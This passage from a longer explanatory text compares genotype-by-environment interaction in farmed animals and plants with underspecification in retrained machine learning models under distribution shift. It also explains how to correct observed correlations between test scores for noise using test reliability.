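Eight strains are too few to estimate r_g well, but larger trials have measured it for many farmed species. In *Estimation of genetic parameters and genotype-by-environment interactions related to acute ammonia stress*, Lu, Luan and colleagues (2017) split 91 families of young Pacific white shrimp between normal seawater (30 parts of salt per thousand) and diluted seawater (5 parts per thousand). They then put 40 shrimp from each family into a tank at each salinity, with enough ammonia to kill nearly all of them within three days. They recorded deaths every hour and collected 7,221 records.

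The genetic correlation between the two salinities was 0.39 for survival time (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.58) and 0.54 for body length. A breeder who selected the families that survived longest in normal seawater would therefore often choose the wrong ones for dilute water.

The shrimp were too small to tag, so families were kept in separate tanks. A tank with slightly worse conditions would have made its family seem genetically weak. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their estimates of heritability. It could also have lowered the genetic correlation, because conditions would have differed between a family's two tanks, although anything that siblings shared before the split would have raised it. The environments also differed in ammonia concentration, which was 32 mg per litre in normal seawater and 18 in dilute, and each salinity had only one rearing pond.

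Sae-Lim, Kause and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic (co)variance of rainbow trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) body weight and its uniformity*, studied a Finnish breeding programme that splits families between fresh water and the sea. The breeding fish live at a freshwater station, but most commercial farming takes place in the Baltic Sea. Fish tested at sea can't return to the station because they might bring disease, so breeders judge their candidates partly by how well their siblings grow in sea cages. The researchers had weights for about 22,000 two-year-old fish from the station and 21,000 from the sea.

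The average weights were close, at 1,094 grams in fresh water and 1,050 at sea, but the genetic correlation was 0.70, so similar averages didn't mean that the same families did best in both places. If the true genetic values follow a bivariate normal distribution, a correlation of 0.70 implies that about one pair in four changes rank between the environments. For the shrimp's survival time, the share would be more than one pair in three.

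Geshnizjani, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of QTLs for genotype × environment interactions in tomato seeds*, used 100 inbred lines from a cross between a commercial tomato and a wild relative. All the mother plants received the same fertiliser until they flowered, then either extra phosphate or very little nitrate while their seeds developed. Geshnizjani and colleagues then measured the seeds and seedlings and calculated how well the lines' ranking under one treatment matched their ranking under the other.

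| Organism and trait | Environments | Correlation | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp, survival time under ammonia | Normal and low salinity | 0.39 | Genetic |
| Shrimp, body length | Normal and low salinity | 0.54 | Genetic |
| Trout, body weight | Freshwater station and sea cages | 0.70 | Genetic |
| Tomato, uniformity of germination | High phosphate and low nitrate | 0.52 | Rank, line averages |
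| Tomato, maximum germination | High phosphate and low nitrate | 0.57 | Rank, line averages |
| Tomato, germination rate | High phosphate and low nitrate | 0.73 | Rank, line averages |
| Tomato, seed weight | High phosphate and low nitrate | 0.80 | Rank, line averages |

The tomato figures are not directly comparable with the others because they include measurement noise, which usually lowers a correlation. Noise also affects some traits more than others. Depending on the conditions, genetic differences accounted for 89% to 96% of the variation in seed weight but only 49% to 75% of the variation in uniformity of germination. Part of the gap between 0.80 and 0.52 may therefore reflect measurement noise rather than a difference in how often the lines change rank.

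The tomato experiment also separated the environment in which a seed develops from the one in which it germinates. Geshnizjani and colleagues placed seeds from both groups of mothers in water, salt solution, a sugar-alcohol solution that makes water harder to absorb, or high heat. These conditions affected average germination much more than the mother's diet did. An engineer could use the same design by training pipelines on two datasets and testing every model under several shifts.

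### Traits, genotypes and timing

Within one experiment, tests can detect interaction much more often for some traits than for others. Saltz and colleagues describe a study of 88 traits in mice in which more than half of the tests for interaction were statistically significant for physiological traits, compared with fewer than 5% for behavioural traits. The effects were of similar size in both groups, so comparing only the share of significant results would exaggerate the difference.

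The choice of environments also matters. When researchers grew yeast on different sugars or exposed it to heat, about half of the gene transcripts they measured showed interaction. In two other yeast studies, which used copper sulphate and different growth media, fewer than 10% did. An engineer who finds a low r_g under blur therefore wouldn't know what to expect when a hospital replaces its scanner.

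The result also depends on which genotypes biologists test. When researchers varied salinity, they found genotype-by-environment interaction for survival in sticklebacks from freshwater populations but not in those from marine populations. A larger sample is more likely to include a genotype with an unusual reaction norm. Likewise, a machine learning test of only five random seeds could easily miss the one model that fails badly under distribution shift.

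The time of measurement can change the result even when the genotypes and environments stay the same. In the heat experiment, researchers measured yeast at intervals from 5 minutes to 2 hours after the temperature rose. In half of the transcripts that showed interaction, the interaction appeared soon after the shock but was no longer detectable once the yeast had acclimatised. Similarly, a model that keeps adapting in use may rank differently on the first hundred blurred photographs than after ten thousand.

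## Retraining one model many times and testing it under shift

Machine-learning researchers can run something like a clonal trial on retrained models. D'Amour and colleagues ran the founding one in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, applying the same procedure to image classifiers, medical models and language models.

### The procedure

The researcher trains the same pipeline many times, changing only one small thing between runs, usually the seed. She then checks that all the runs score about the same on the held-out test. If they don't, differences under shift may only mean that some runs trained badly. Finally, she evaluates every run on one or more stress tests.

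A stress test can change the whole test set, for example by pixelating every photograph. It can also divide an ordinary test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and score each group separately. Or it can change one detail of an input, such as "man" to "woman", and check whether the answer changes when it shouldn't.

D'Amour and colleagues check the size, predictability and consistency of the differences between runs. They judge size by comparing the spread of scores on the stress test with the spread on the held-out test, or with the gaps between entirely different models. They judge predictability by correlating the runs' ranks on the two tests. A high correlation would mean that the held-out test had already separated the good runs from the bad ones, so the runs were not really tied.

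Consistency is about whether the runs really treat the shifted inputs differently or whether some were just lucky with the test items. Luck matters more when the stress test is small. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten retrained models for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test, but the camera test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary one. Even after allowing for the difference in size, they found that chance was unlikely to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

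The evidence was weaker for ten models that classified skin conditions. The models differed more in accuracy on images of two skin types than on the full set. They often differed as much on random sets of 437 images, the number for one skin type (p = 0.29), but seldom on random sets of 798, the number for the other (p = 0.03).

### Fifty image classifiers

In the largest of the image experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard classifier, 50 times with different seeds on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger model already trained on about 300 million images, 30 times. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

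| Test | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated photographs were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 runs would be about 11 points apart. The choice of images can't explain this spread, because with 50,000 images it would move a score by only about 0.2 points.

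The ResNet-50 runs differed little under altered brightness or on ObjectNet, and the BiT runs differed most under altered contrast rather than pixelation. A researcher who had tested only altered brightness might have concluded that the seed made little difference.

All the runs shared most of the accuracy loss from pixelation. Average accuracy fell by 56 points, and even the best of the 50 runs probably scored only about 25%, so choosing a better seed would have recovered little of the loss. Underspecification explains only the differences between runs, not this shared loss.

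Held-out scores predicted scores on altered photographs poorly, since every 95% confidence interval for the correlation included zero. The true correlations may still not be zero, because 50 runs would often fail to detect a correlation of 0.25, and the tiny differences on ordinary photographs may be mostly noise. The rank correlation between held-out and ObjectNet scores was 0.22 for ResNet-50, with an interval that also included zero, and 0.47 for BiT, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71.

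The ResNet-50 runs had similar accuracy on ObjectNet, but they often classified different photographs correctly. On average, two runs gave different answers to 51% of ObjectNet photographs, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photographs from the same categories.

### Interchangeable features

It is hard to tell why two training runs of an image classifier respond differently to pixelation, so D'Amour and colleagues also studied a much simpler kind of model, the polygenic risk score. It adds up the small effects of many gene variants to predict a trait, in this case the pressure inside the eye. The data came from the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

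D'Amour and colleagues found 4,054 genetic variants associated with eye pressure and sorted them into 129 clusters. People tend to inherit the variants in a cluster together, so a genetic score needs only one from each. They built 1,000 scores, varying which variant represented each cluster, much as other experiments vary the random seed.

The 1,000 scores had similar errors when they predicted eye pressure in British people outside the training set. The errors differed far more from score to score for people the researchers classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20). A standard method of picking the representatives did slightly better than random choice for the British group but no better for the non-British group.

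Suppose, for example, that variant X raises eye pressure and its neighbour Y has no effect, but the two have a correlation of 0.98 among British people. A score that uses Y captures 0.98², or 96%, of the variance that X would have explained, and a held-out test could easily miss the difference. In a population with a different ancestry, the correlation between X and Y might be 0.6. The score still gives Y the weight fitted to the British data, so it captures only 2 × 0.98 × 0.6 − 0.98², or 22%, of the variance that X would explain. If X has the same effect in both populations, a score that used X would lose nothing.

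Each real score involves 129 such choices, and good and bad choices perform almost equally well on the British data. In the example, X is slightly better than Y at home and much better abroad. This may be why the observed correlation was weak but positive.

The ink marks and ragged borders in the skin-lesion example are interchangeable in the same way, and D'Amour and colleagues found a similar case in hospital records. They trained 15 models to predict kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The time of a blood test is informative about the patient, because routine tests are usually done in the morning, while patients who need closer monitoring have extra ones later. But the time also depends on hospital routine, which could change.

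A model trained without the time stamps scored 36.8 on the main measure of accuracy, while the 15 models that had them scored between 34.6 and 36.6, so the time stamps were unnecessary for a good score. The researchers could also recover the time of day from that model's internal state with 85% accuracy, so other parts of the record must have carried much of the same information.

The original models relied on the timing of tests in different ways. D'Amour and colleagues changed the time on early-morning records to late evening and removed the blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. After these changes, two models that differed only in seed dropped similar numbers of warnings, 1,700 and 1,663, but only 646 of the dropped warnings were the same.

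Underspecification can occur without duplicate features. At the start of an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person is infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.3 per day if β is 0.5 and D is 5, and also if β is 0.4 and D is 10. In the standard epidemic model, about 23% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. If a forecaster fits only the early counts, the predicted peak will depend on where the fitting procedure starts.

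D'Amour and colleagues proved that two runs of a simplified neural network with random features can have the same in-distribution error, while a small, specially chosen shift roughly triples the error of one and barely affects the other. Someone free to design the shift could therefore make either run the worse one, so a reversal on a stress test matters only if the shift resembles something the model is likely to encounter.

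### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

A language model is pretrained on a large body of general text and later fine-tuned, and each stage has its own seed. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times for each task. The design is like a genetics experiment with five families of 20 members each.

One task was to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. The 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test measured the correlation between a model's choices and the actual share of women in each occupation, even though the wording of each sentence determined the answer. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model.

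Another task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models often learn to predict that it does when the sentences share most of their words. A stress test called HANS contains pairs for which that shortcut fails. For example, "The nurse was thanked by the driver" does not imply "The nurse thanked the driver".

The table shows how well accuracy on the ordinary task predicted rank on each stress test. The last column estimates the share of the variance that came from the pretraining seed. The estimate is (F − 1)/(F − 1 + 20), where F is the study's F statistic, which compares variation between pretrainings with variation within them.

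| Measure | Rank correlation with ordinary accuracy | Variance from pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, ordinary accuracy | – | 71% |
| Pronouns, reliance on gender | 0.08 | 26% |
| Inference, ordinary accuracy | – | 3% |
| Inference, HANS | 0.07 | 16% |
| Inference, added negation | 0.17 | 48% |
| Inference, numerical reasoning | 0.18 | 36% |
| Inference, spelling errors | 0.40 | 55% |

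These shares are rough because they come from only five pretrainings. They still suggest that a researcher who downloads one pretrained model and fine-tunes it 100 times will miss part of the variation, just as a breeder who tested 100 members of one family would. Ordinary accuracy correlated somewhat with how well a model handled spelling errors but hardly at all with its score on HANS.

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a single stress-test result applies to one trained model, not to its architecture. On StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes, the five pretrained versions of BERT differed by 3.35 points. That was more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, design and training data.

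The seed is only one of the arbitrary choices in a pipeline. Engineers also choose a learning rate, a batch size and a way of setting the initial weights, and often several options give the same held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues therefore expect experiments that change only the seed to underestimate the problem.

### A benchmark where the spread barely grew

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) reported a much smaller effect. They assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or wildlife photographs from new cameras, and trained at least three models on each. For eight of the datasets, the standard deviation across runs averaged 2.6 percentage points under shift and 2.0 in-distribution. They left out the other two, product reviews and online comments, whose shifted scores covered a small group of cases and would have varied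 more anyway.

Koh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small difference. Each of their training sets combined data from several sources, such as different hospitals, so a feature that worked in only one source would have been less useful. They also used a separate set of shifted data to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. In the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, the pipeline could return any model that did well in-distribution.

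Both reasons are plausible, but the comparison is less direct than it looks. The tumour-detection models' scores already varied in-distribution, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points compared with 6.4 under shift, so these models would have failed the first check in the retraining procedure. For five of the eight datasets, the in-distribution figure came from separate models trained on a different mixture of data. Each run on those datasets has either an in-distribution score or a score under shift, but not both, so nobody can draw its reaction norm.

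The spread between runs can also stay the same under shift while their ranking changes. Three runs could score 70, 72 and 74 in-distribution and 54, 52 and 50 under shift, with the same standard deviation but the opposite order. The WILDS results are good evidence that a shift need not greatly widen the differences between seeds, but they don't show whether the seeds that do best in-distribution also do best under shift.

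### Six seeds of a speech model

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) tested more directly whether varied training data helps in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B with six seeds on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings. They measured the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words, on similar recordings and on Common Voice, a collection of clips from many speakers.

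The six models' error rates differed by up to 0.04 points on the clear audiobook test and up to 8.57 points on Common Voice. The seed with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. With six seeds, that would happen one time in six even if the two rankings were unrelated, so it proves little by itself. The difference in spread is much stronger evidence. In a repeat with a model whose language component was four times as large, three seeds differed by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

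Some of the extra spread came from difficulty rather than the change of source. The standard deviation as a percentage of the average error was 1.1% on clear audiobooks, 4.7% on harder audiobooks and 18.6% on Common Voice.

Every run started from the same released weights, so the seed could affect training only through the order of the examples and through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. When Ginjala and colleagues turned dropout off, the standard deviation on their main measure was still 78% as large. This points to the order of the examples, although they did not rule out small differences in how the hardware added up numbers.

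The main measure was a fairness gap, the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. Fairness studies usually train one system and report only the uncertainty from the choice of recordings. For Black speakers, that uncertainty was 1.76 points wide, while results across the six seeds differed by 4.68 points.

Ginjala and colleagues also varied how much the model compressed the audio before passing it to the language component. In a balanced comparison of three seeds and three levels of compression, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the ethnic gap and compression for 8%. With the same models and recordings, compression accounted for about 90% of the variation in the gaps between genders and between age groups, so the importance of the seed depended on the trait.

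More data helped when it was also more varied. With 960 hours of training data, including harder recordings, the seed had a larger effect than compression in only 6 of 30 combinations of speaker group and fairness measure, down from 23. A researcher would need one seed per system, instead of five, to detect a given difference in the ratio of worst to best error rates across ethnic groups.

More of the same data instead increased the spread between seeds. The spread grew by 37% when the researchers increased the clear recordings from 100 to 460 hours, and it also grew when they trained three times over the same 460 hours. These results fit the explanation that Koh and colleagues gave for WILDS. But when Ginjala and colleagues varied the mixture of recordings and kept their number constant, the effect was not statistically significant, so they could not separate the effect of variety from that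 of quantity.

### Accuracy and other traits in a Greek-language model

Even when accuracy varies greatly with the seed, other traits of the same models may hardly change. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training data and methods, they retrained one configuration with only the seed changed and tested the resulting models on 1,000 Greek questions.

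| Seed | Accuracy | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 10% | 1.00 |
| 43 | 68.7% | 41% | 1.00 |
| 44 | 76.4% | 3% | 1.00 |

The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect they had attributed to better data or methods, and they withdrew five conclusions. The range is very uncertain because it comes from only three runs. They estimated the standard deviation at 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7.

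The worst run also failed most often to put its answer in the requested form, so some of its lost accuracy may come from formatting rather than reasoning. Its largest drop was on logic questions, where it scored 35.6, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 for the other two runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trace a similar swing in one of their models to a tendency to answer "unknown" when the right answer was "true".

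All three models reasoned in Greek, which the original model never did in 1,000 attempts. A score at its ceiling has little room to vary, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos regard the length of the reasoning as better evidence of stability. Length ranged from 132 to 152 words, a spread of 14% of the average, which is slightly more than the 10% for accuracy. It counts as stable only in comparison with the effect of fine-tuning, which had reduced it from about 1,010 words to about 150. A 20-word spread is small beside that change, but the 7.7-point spread in accuracy is enough to hide the effects they were looking for.

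Kirouane and Petrocheilos did not follow the full retraining procedure. They did not first show that the three runs tied on data like the training set, so the results are evidence of sensitivity to the seed but not necessarily of underspecification.

### What differs inside the models

None of these experiments shows what the seed changed inside the network. Yang and Park (2026) investigated this in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, using 278 small transformers that differed only in their pretraining seed. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, and the text never gave its location, so a model had to build something like a map to do well.

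Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on the new task of giving the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The shifted test mixed cities from the two groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle. Random guessing would score 0.06, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10.

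The models' final pretraining losses, which measure their errors in predicting the text, lay within a 5% band. Their scores on the shifted test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, but 216 of the 278 models did not exceed 0.205, the level Yang and Park required as evidence of any generalisation between regions. Only 15 reached 0.30.

The models' pretraining losses were not exactly equal, and models with a lower loss tended to generalise better (r = −0.41). But the 27 models with the lowest loss included only 2 of the 15 that generalised best. As a stricter check, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point where each reached the same loss. The scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45 and correlated at 0.84 with the scores from the end of pretraining.

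The fine-tuning seed mattered less than the pretraining seed, which accounted for 74% of the variance in a random sample of 43 pretrained models, each fine-tuned with ten seeds. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found a similar pattern in larger language models. They fine-tuned each model with three seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number. The fine-tuning seed made a small difference, but the pattern of biases depended mainly on the pretrained model. But the pretrained models differed in design and training data, so the result does not isolate the effect of the pretraining seed.

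Yang and Park took ten seeds, combined the initial weights of each with the data order of every other, and pretrained all 90 new combinations. A seed's original score barely predicted how well its initial weights or its data order would perform in a new combination. A good seed's success therefore depended on the pairing of the two, much as a potato clone's yield can depend on a particular combination of gene variants. Yang and Park trained each combination only once, so their results show a general pattern but don't give a reliable score for any one pair.

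They suspected that the models differed in their representations, the internal patterns of activity that stand for each city. They first tested this in a separate version of the experiment, supplying a good representation directly by feeding each city's true coordinates into the network throughout training. The average score on the shifted test rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they gave each city the coordinates of another, the score stayed at 0.17. The improvement therefore came from the correct coordinates and not just from an extra label for each city.

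Next, they tried to transfer a representation that a model had learned on its own, using one of the best models as the teacher and two poor ones as recipients. They trained each recipient's internal activity to match the teacher's, first on ordinary pretraining text and then during fine-tuning. The recipients' scores rose from about 0.1 or less to 0.28 and 0.27.

For comparison, they trained the same recipients to match the teacher's outputs instead. The recipients then agreed with the teacher's predictions slightly more often than before, but both scored only 0.07 on the shifted test. The teacher and the recipients had agreed on 81% of predictions from the start, so the outputs revealed little about the difference that mattered. The models behaved alike on the training distribution but differed in something that fine-tuning would later depend on, which makes this a causal version of the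 argument about underspecification.

Yang and Park repeated the transfer with 274 teachers and one recipient. Better teachers generally produced a better recipient (r = 0.70), although the teachers' scores came from a form of fine-tuning that restricts changes to the representation.

The experiment is limited because researchers can write down the correct answer for a map of cities as two coordinates, which they cannot do for most of what a language model learns. The transfer was also only partly successful, reaching 0.28, far below the 0.90 possible with the true coordinates. Although the representation determined how well a model generalised, Yang and Park found no simple property of it that reliably predicted which models would generalise well.

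The researchers reproduced the transfer in Pythia, a family of public language models. They used two of its smaller sizes, each with ten public pretraining runs that differ only in seed. The task was to combine two facts about invented people, such as the city where someone lives and the country that city is in. At 160 million parameters, the weakest seed scored 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.403 with a stronger seed's representation as the target. It reached only 0.256 when the target was its own earlier representation, so most of the gain came from the stronger seed. The method also worked at 410 million parameters, but only in the later layers. The Greek-language model was about 85 times as large as the 410-million-parameter model, and nobody has shown that the same cause operates at that scale.

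## Estimating the correlation between environments when models nearly tie

Among the 50 ResNet-50 classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues retrained, accuracy on ordinary photographs had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with accuracy on ObjectNet. The correlation may be low because the runs that are truly better on ordinary photographs are no better on ObjectNet. Or the test on ordinary photographs may be too noisy to identify the better runs, in which case its scores would predict little even if the true abilities were closely related. Geneticists face the same ambiguity when two field trials barely agree, and they have ways to estimate how much of the disagreement is noise.

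### From observed scores to r_g

*Standard error of the genetic correlation* (Bijma and Bastiaansen, 2014) calculates the genetic correlation, r_g, as the covariance of the genetic values in the two environments divided by the product of their standard deviations. A trained model's "genetic value" is the accuracy it would have on unlimited test items from one environment. Engineers see only its score on a finite test, which is that accuracy plus noise.

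Noise that is uncorrelated between the two environments leaves the covariance unchanged on average but increases both standard deviations, so the observed correlation shrinks. Suppose the true values have a variance of 1 in each environment and an r_g of 0.8. Noise with a variance of 3 on the held-out test raises the observed variance to 4, and noise with a variance of 0.25 on the shifted test raises it to 1.25. The observed correlation is then 0.8/√(4 × 1.25), or 0.36.

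Reliability is the share of the observed variance that is real, which here is 1/4 = 0.25 for the held-out test and 1/1.25 = 0.8 for the shifted one. The general rule is

r_observed = r_g × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the two reliabilities. Dividing the observed 0.36 by √(0.25 × 0.8) gives back the true 0.8.

Foresters sometimes skip this correction and correlate family averages. Isik (2015), in *Genetic Correlations*, explains that with enough trees per family, the average comes close to the family's genetic value. The shortcut can be biased when heritabilities are low, and retrained models that nearly tie are in a similar position.

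The rule also fails if the two tests share noise. The pixelated ImageNet photographs are altered copies of the ordinary ones, so a run that happens to recognise an odd-looking teapot may get credit for it in both tests, which inflates the covariance. An engineer can avoid this by measuring ordinary accuracy on half of the photographs and pixelated accuracy on copies of the other half.

### The two-trait mixed model

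Breeders usually estimate r_g with a mixed model, which separates genetic differences from noise and correlates the genetic part in one step. Agha, Mekkawy and colleagues (2018), in *Breeding for robustness*, used one to compare the growth of farmed tilapia in Malaysia, India and China, all descended from the same Malaysian breeding programme. The model treated body weight in each country as a separate trait. It described each fish's weight as the sum of known influences such as sex and age, the fish's genetic value, an effect of the surroundings that siblings shared, and a residual.

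No fish lived in two countries, so the pedigree was needed to link data from the countries. The software searched for the variances and covariances that made the recorded weights most probable, given how the fish were related. The resulting genetic correlation was about 0.70 between Malaysia and China, 0.37 between Malaysia and India, and 0.33 between China and India.

Training runs need no pedigree, because the same run can take every test. Let the score of run *i* on test item *j* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In each environment, the model is

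score = *d*ⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

where *d* is how easy the item is, *u* is how much better or worse the run is than average, and *e* is everything else. Fitting two environments together gives the variance of *u* in each and the covariance between them, and these three numbers give r_g.

When every run has a score on every test, the mixed model and the reliability correction should give similar estimates. The mixed model is more useful when some scores are missing, but it still needs enough runs with scores in both environments. In simulations for radiata pine, *Genotype by environment interaction for growth and Dothistroma resistance and clonal connectivity* varied how many clones two sites shared. With 35 to 50 shared families and ten shared clones in each, the estimated correlation was about 0.58, with a standard error below 0.1. With 5 to 15 shared families and two clones in each, the poor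 overlap lowered the estimate to about 0.5, which overstated the interaction, and raised the standard error to between 0.2 and 0.27.

The number of correlations to estimate grows quickly with the number of environments. Bussiman, Lourenco and colleagues (2025), in *Genotype-by-environment interaction with high-dimensional environmental data*, treated pig growth on each of 11 farms as a separate trait, which means estimating 55 correlations. The farms had between 122 and 11,924 growth records each, and Bussiman and colleagues note that this kind of model needs a substantial number of records in every environment. An engineer with 11 stress tests would also have 55 correlations to estimate, perhaps from only 50 runs.

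### Reliability from a split test set

An engineer can estimate the reliability of a test by splitting its items into two halves at random and correlating the runs' scores on the two halves. If that correlation is *r*, the reliability of the full test is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), because the full test has twice as many items as each half. A correlation of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.67, and 0.05 gives about 0.10.

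In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same network 60,000 times for each of several training lengths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. He scored every run separately on the odd-numbered and even-numbered test photographs. After short training, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other. After 64 passes over the training data, that relationship had almost disappeared. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter were only 0.02 percentage points better than average.

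The fully trained runs made nearly independent errors. For example, 36.2% of them classified one photograph correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were unrelated, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. A run's total score was therefore much like the number of heads from tossing 10,000 differently weighted coins, with some runs scoring higher by chance.

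Jordan turned this into a more precise estimate of the real variance between runs. If a share *p* of the runs get an item wrong, that item's result has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Adding these variances over all *n* items and dividing by *n*² gives the variance in scores that independent errors would produce. Jordan subtracts this from the observed variance, multiplies the remainder by *n*/(*n* − 1), and proves that the result is an unbiased estimate of the real variance. Dividing this estimate by the observed variance gives the reliabilities in the last column. The standard deviations are in percentage points.

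| Network and test | Observed standard deviation | Estimated real standard deviation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes over the data | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 | 0.08 |
| BERT-base, sentence pairs | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| BERT-large, sentence pairs | 2.24 | 2.08 | 0.86 |

Reliability depends on the models as well as on the test. The two BERT models took the same test, but fine-tuning the larger one was unstable, so its runs really differed in quality. Heritability is likewise higher in a genetically varied herd than in a uniform one.

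The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage cannot replace this calculation because it overestimates the chance differences between runs. For the fully trained CIFAR-10 runs, it gives 0.23 points, which is more than their entire observed spread of 0.149 and so implies a reliability below zero. The formula estimates how much a score would change with a new set of photographs, but all the runs are tested on the same photographs and classify most of them the same way, so their scores differ less by chance.

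The real differences between runs were much larger under distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 classifiers on ImageNet and estimated the real standard deviation of their accuracy on five test sets. It was 0.034 points on the ordinary test set and 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, which was meant to have the same distribution. It was 0.179 on ObjectNet, 0.181 on ImageNet-R, which contains many sketch-like images, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. Jordan says the cause of the increase is unknown, but cites a theory that models depend more on their starting weights when a test contains inputs unlike anything in training.

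### Correcting the ResNet-50 correlation

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.06 to 0.47 for the correlation of 0.22. The paper doesn't report reliabilities, so the ones in this table are assumptions chosen only to illustrate the correction.

| Assumed reliability, ImageNet | Assumed reliability, ObjectNet | Corrected correlation | Interval |
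|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.55 | −0.15 to 1.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.10 | −0.30 to 2.35 |

The first row turns a weak correlation into a moderate one, and its interval already runs past 1, the highest value a correlation can have. In the second row, even the estimate is impossible. Nothing has gone wrong with the arithmetic. The correction multiplies the observed correlation by 2.5 in the first row and by 5 in the second, and it multiplies the sampling error by the same amount. The true intervals would be wider still, because these treat the reliabilities as known. (The 0.22 is also a rank correlation, whereas the rule is for ordinary ones, but for normally distributed scores converting it would only change it to 0.23.)

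Fitting a mixed model would not make the data more informative. The software usually keeps the estimate of r_g between −1 and 1, so it might report exactly 1 instead of 1.10.

If all the runs had the same true accuracy in-distribution, r_g would be zero divided by zero. Real runs differ slightly, but the closer they come to a tie, the more the estimate depends on a tiny variance that is hard to measure. This is a problem for the study of underspecification, which deliberately looks for models that tie, whereas a breeder would rarely try to estimate r_g in a herd with almost no genetic variation.

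The permutation tests by D'Amour and colleagues give some idea of the actual reliabilities. The tests compared the spread in the runs' accuracy with the spread expected if errors were distributed among the runs at random. For the 50 ResNet-50 runs, the spread on ImageNet was consistent with chance (p = 0.203), but the spread on ObjectNet was larger than chance would readily produce (p = 0.002). This agrees with Jordan's result for a smaller network.

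If the scores are roughly normal, we can convert these p-values into reliabilities. With 50 runs, a p-value of 0.203 means that the observed variance was about 16% higher than expected by chance, which gives a reliability of about 0.14. On ObjectNet the variance was about 68% higher, which gives a reliability of about 0.4, half the 0.8 assumed in the table. With these rough values, the corrected correlation is 0.93 and the interval runs from −0.25 to 1.98. The 50 runs are therefore compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a perfect positive one.

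A p-value of 0.203 also doesn't prove that the runs were equally good on ordinary photographs. If the true reliability were 0.08, as in Jordan's ResNet-18 runs, a test with 50 runs would give a significant result only about one time in eight.

Across 30 runs of BiT, the larger image model, the spread in ImageNet scores looked like chance (p = 0.474), yet those scores had a correlation of 0.47 with ObjectNet scores. If the ImageNet differences were pure noise, they couldn't predict ObjectNet scores. Even with an r_g of 1, a correlation of 0.47 would require an ImageNet reliability of at least 0.22. Either the correlation was partly luck or the permutation test missed some real differences, and with only 30 runs, both are plausible.

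### What 1,000 runs can show

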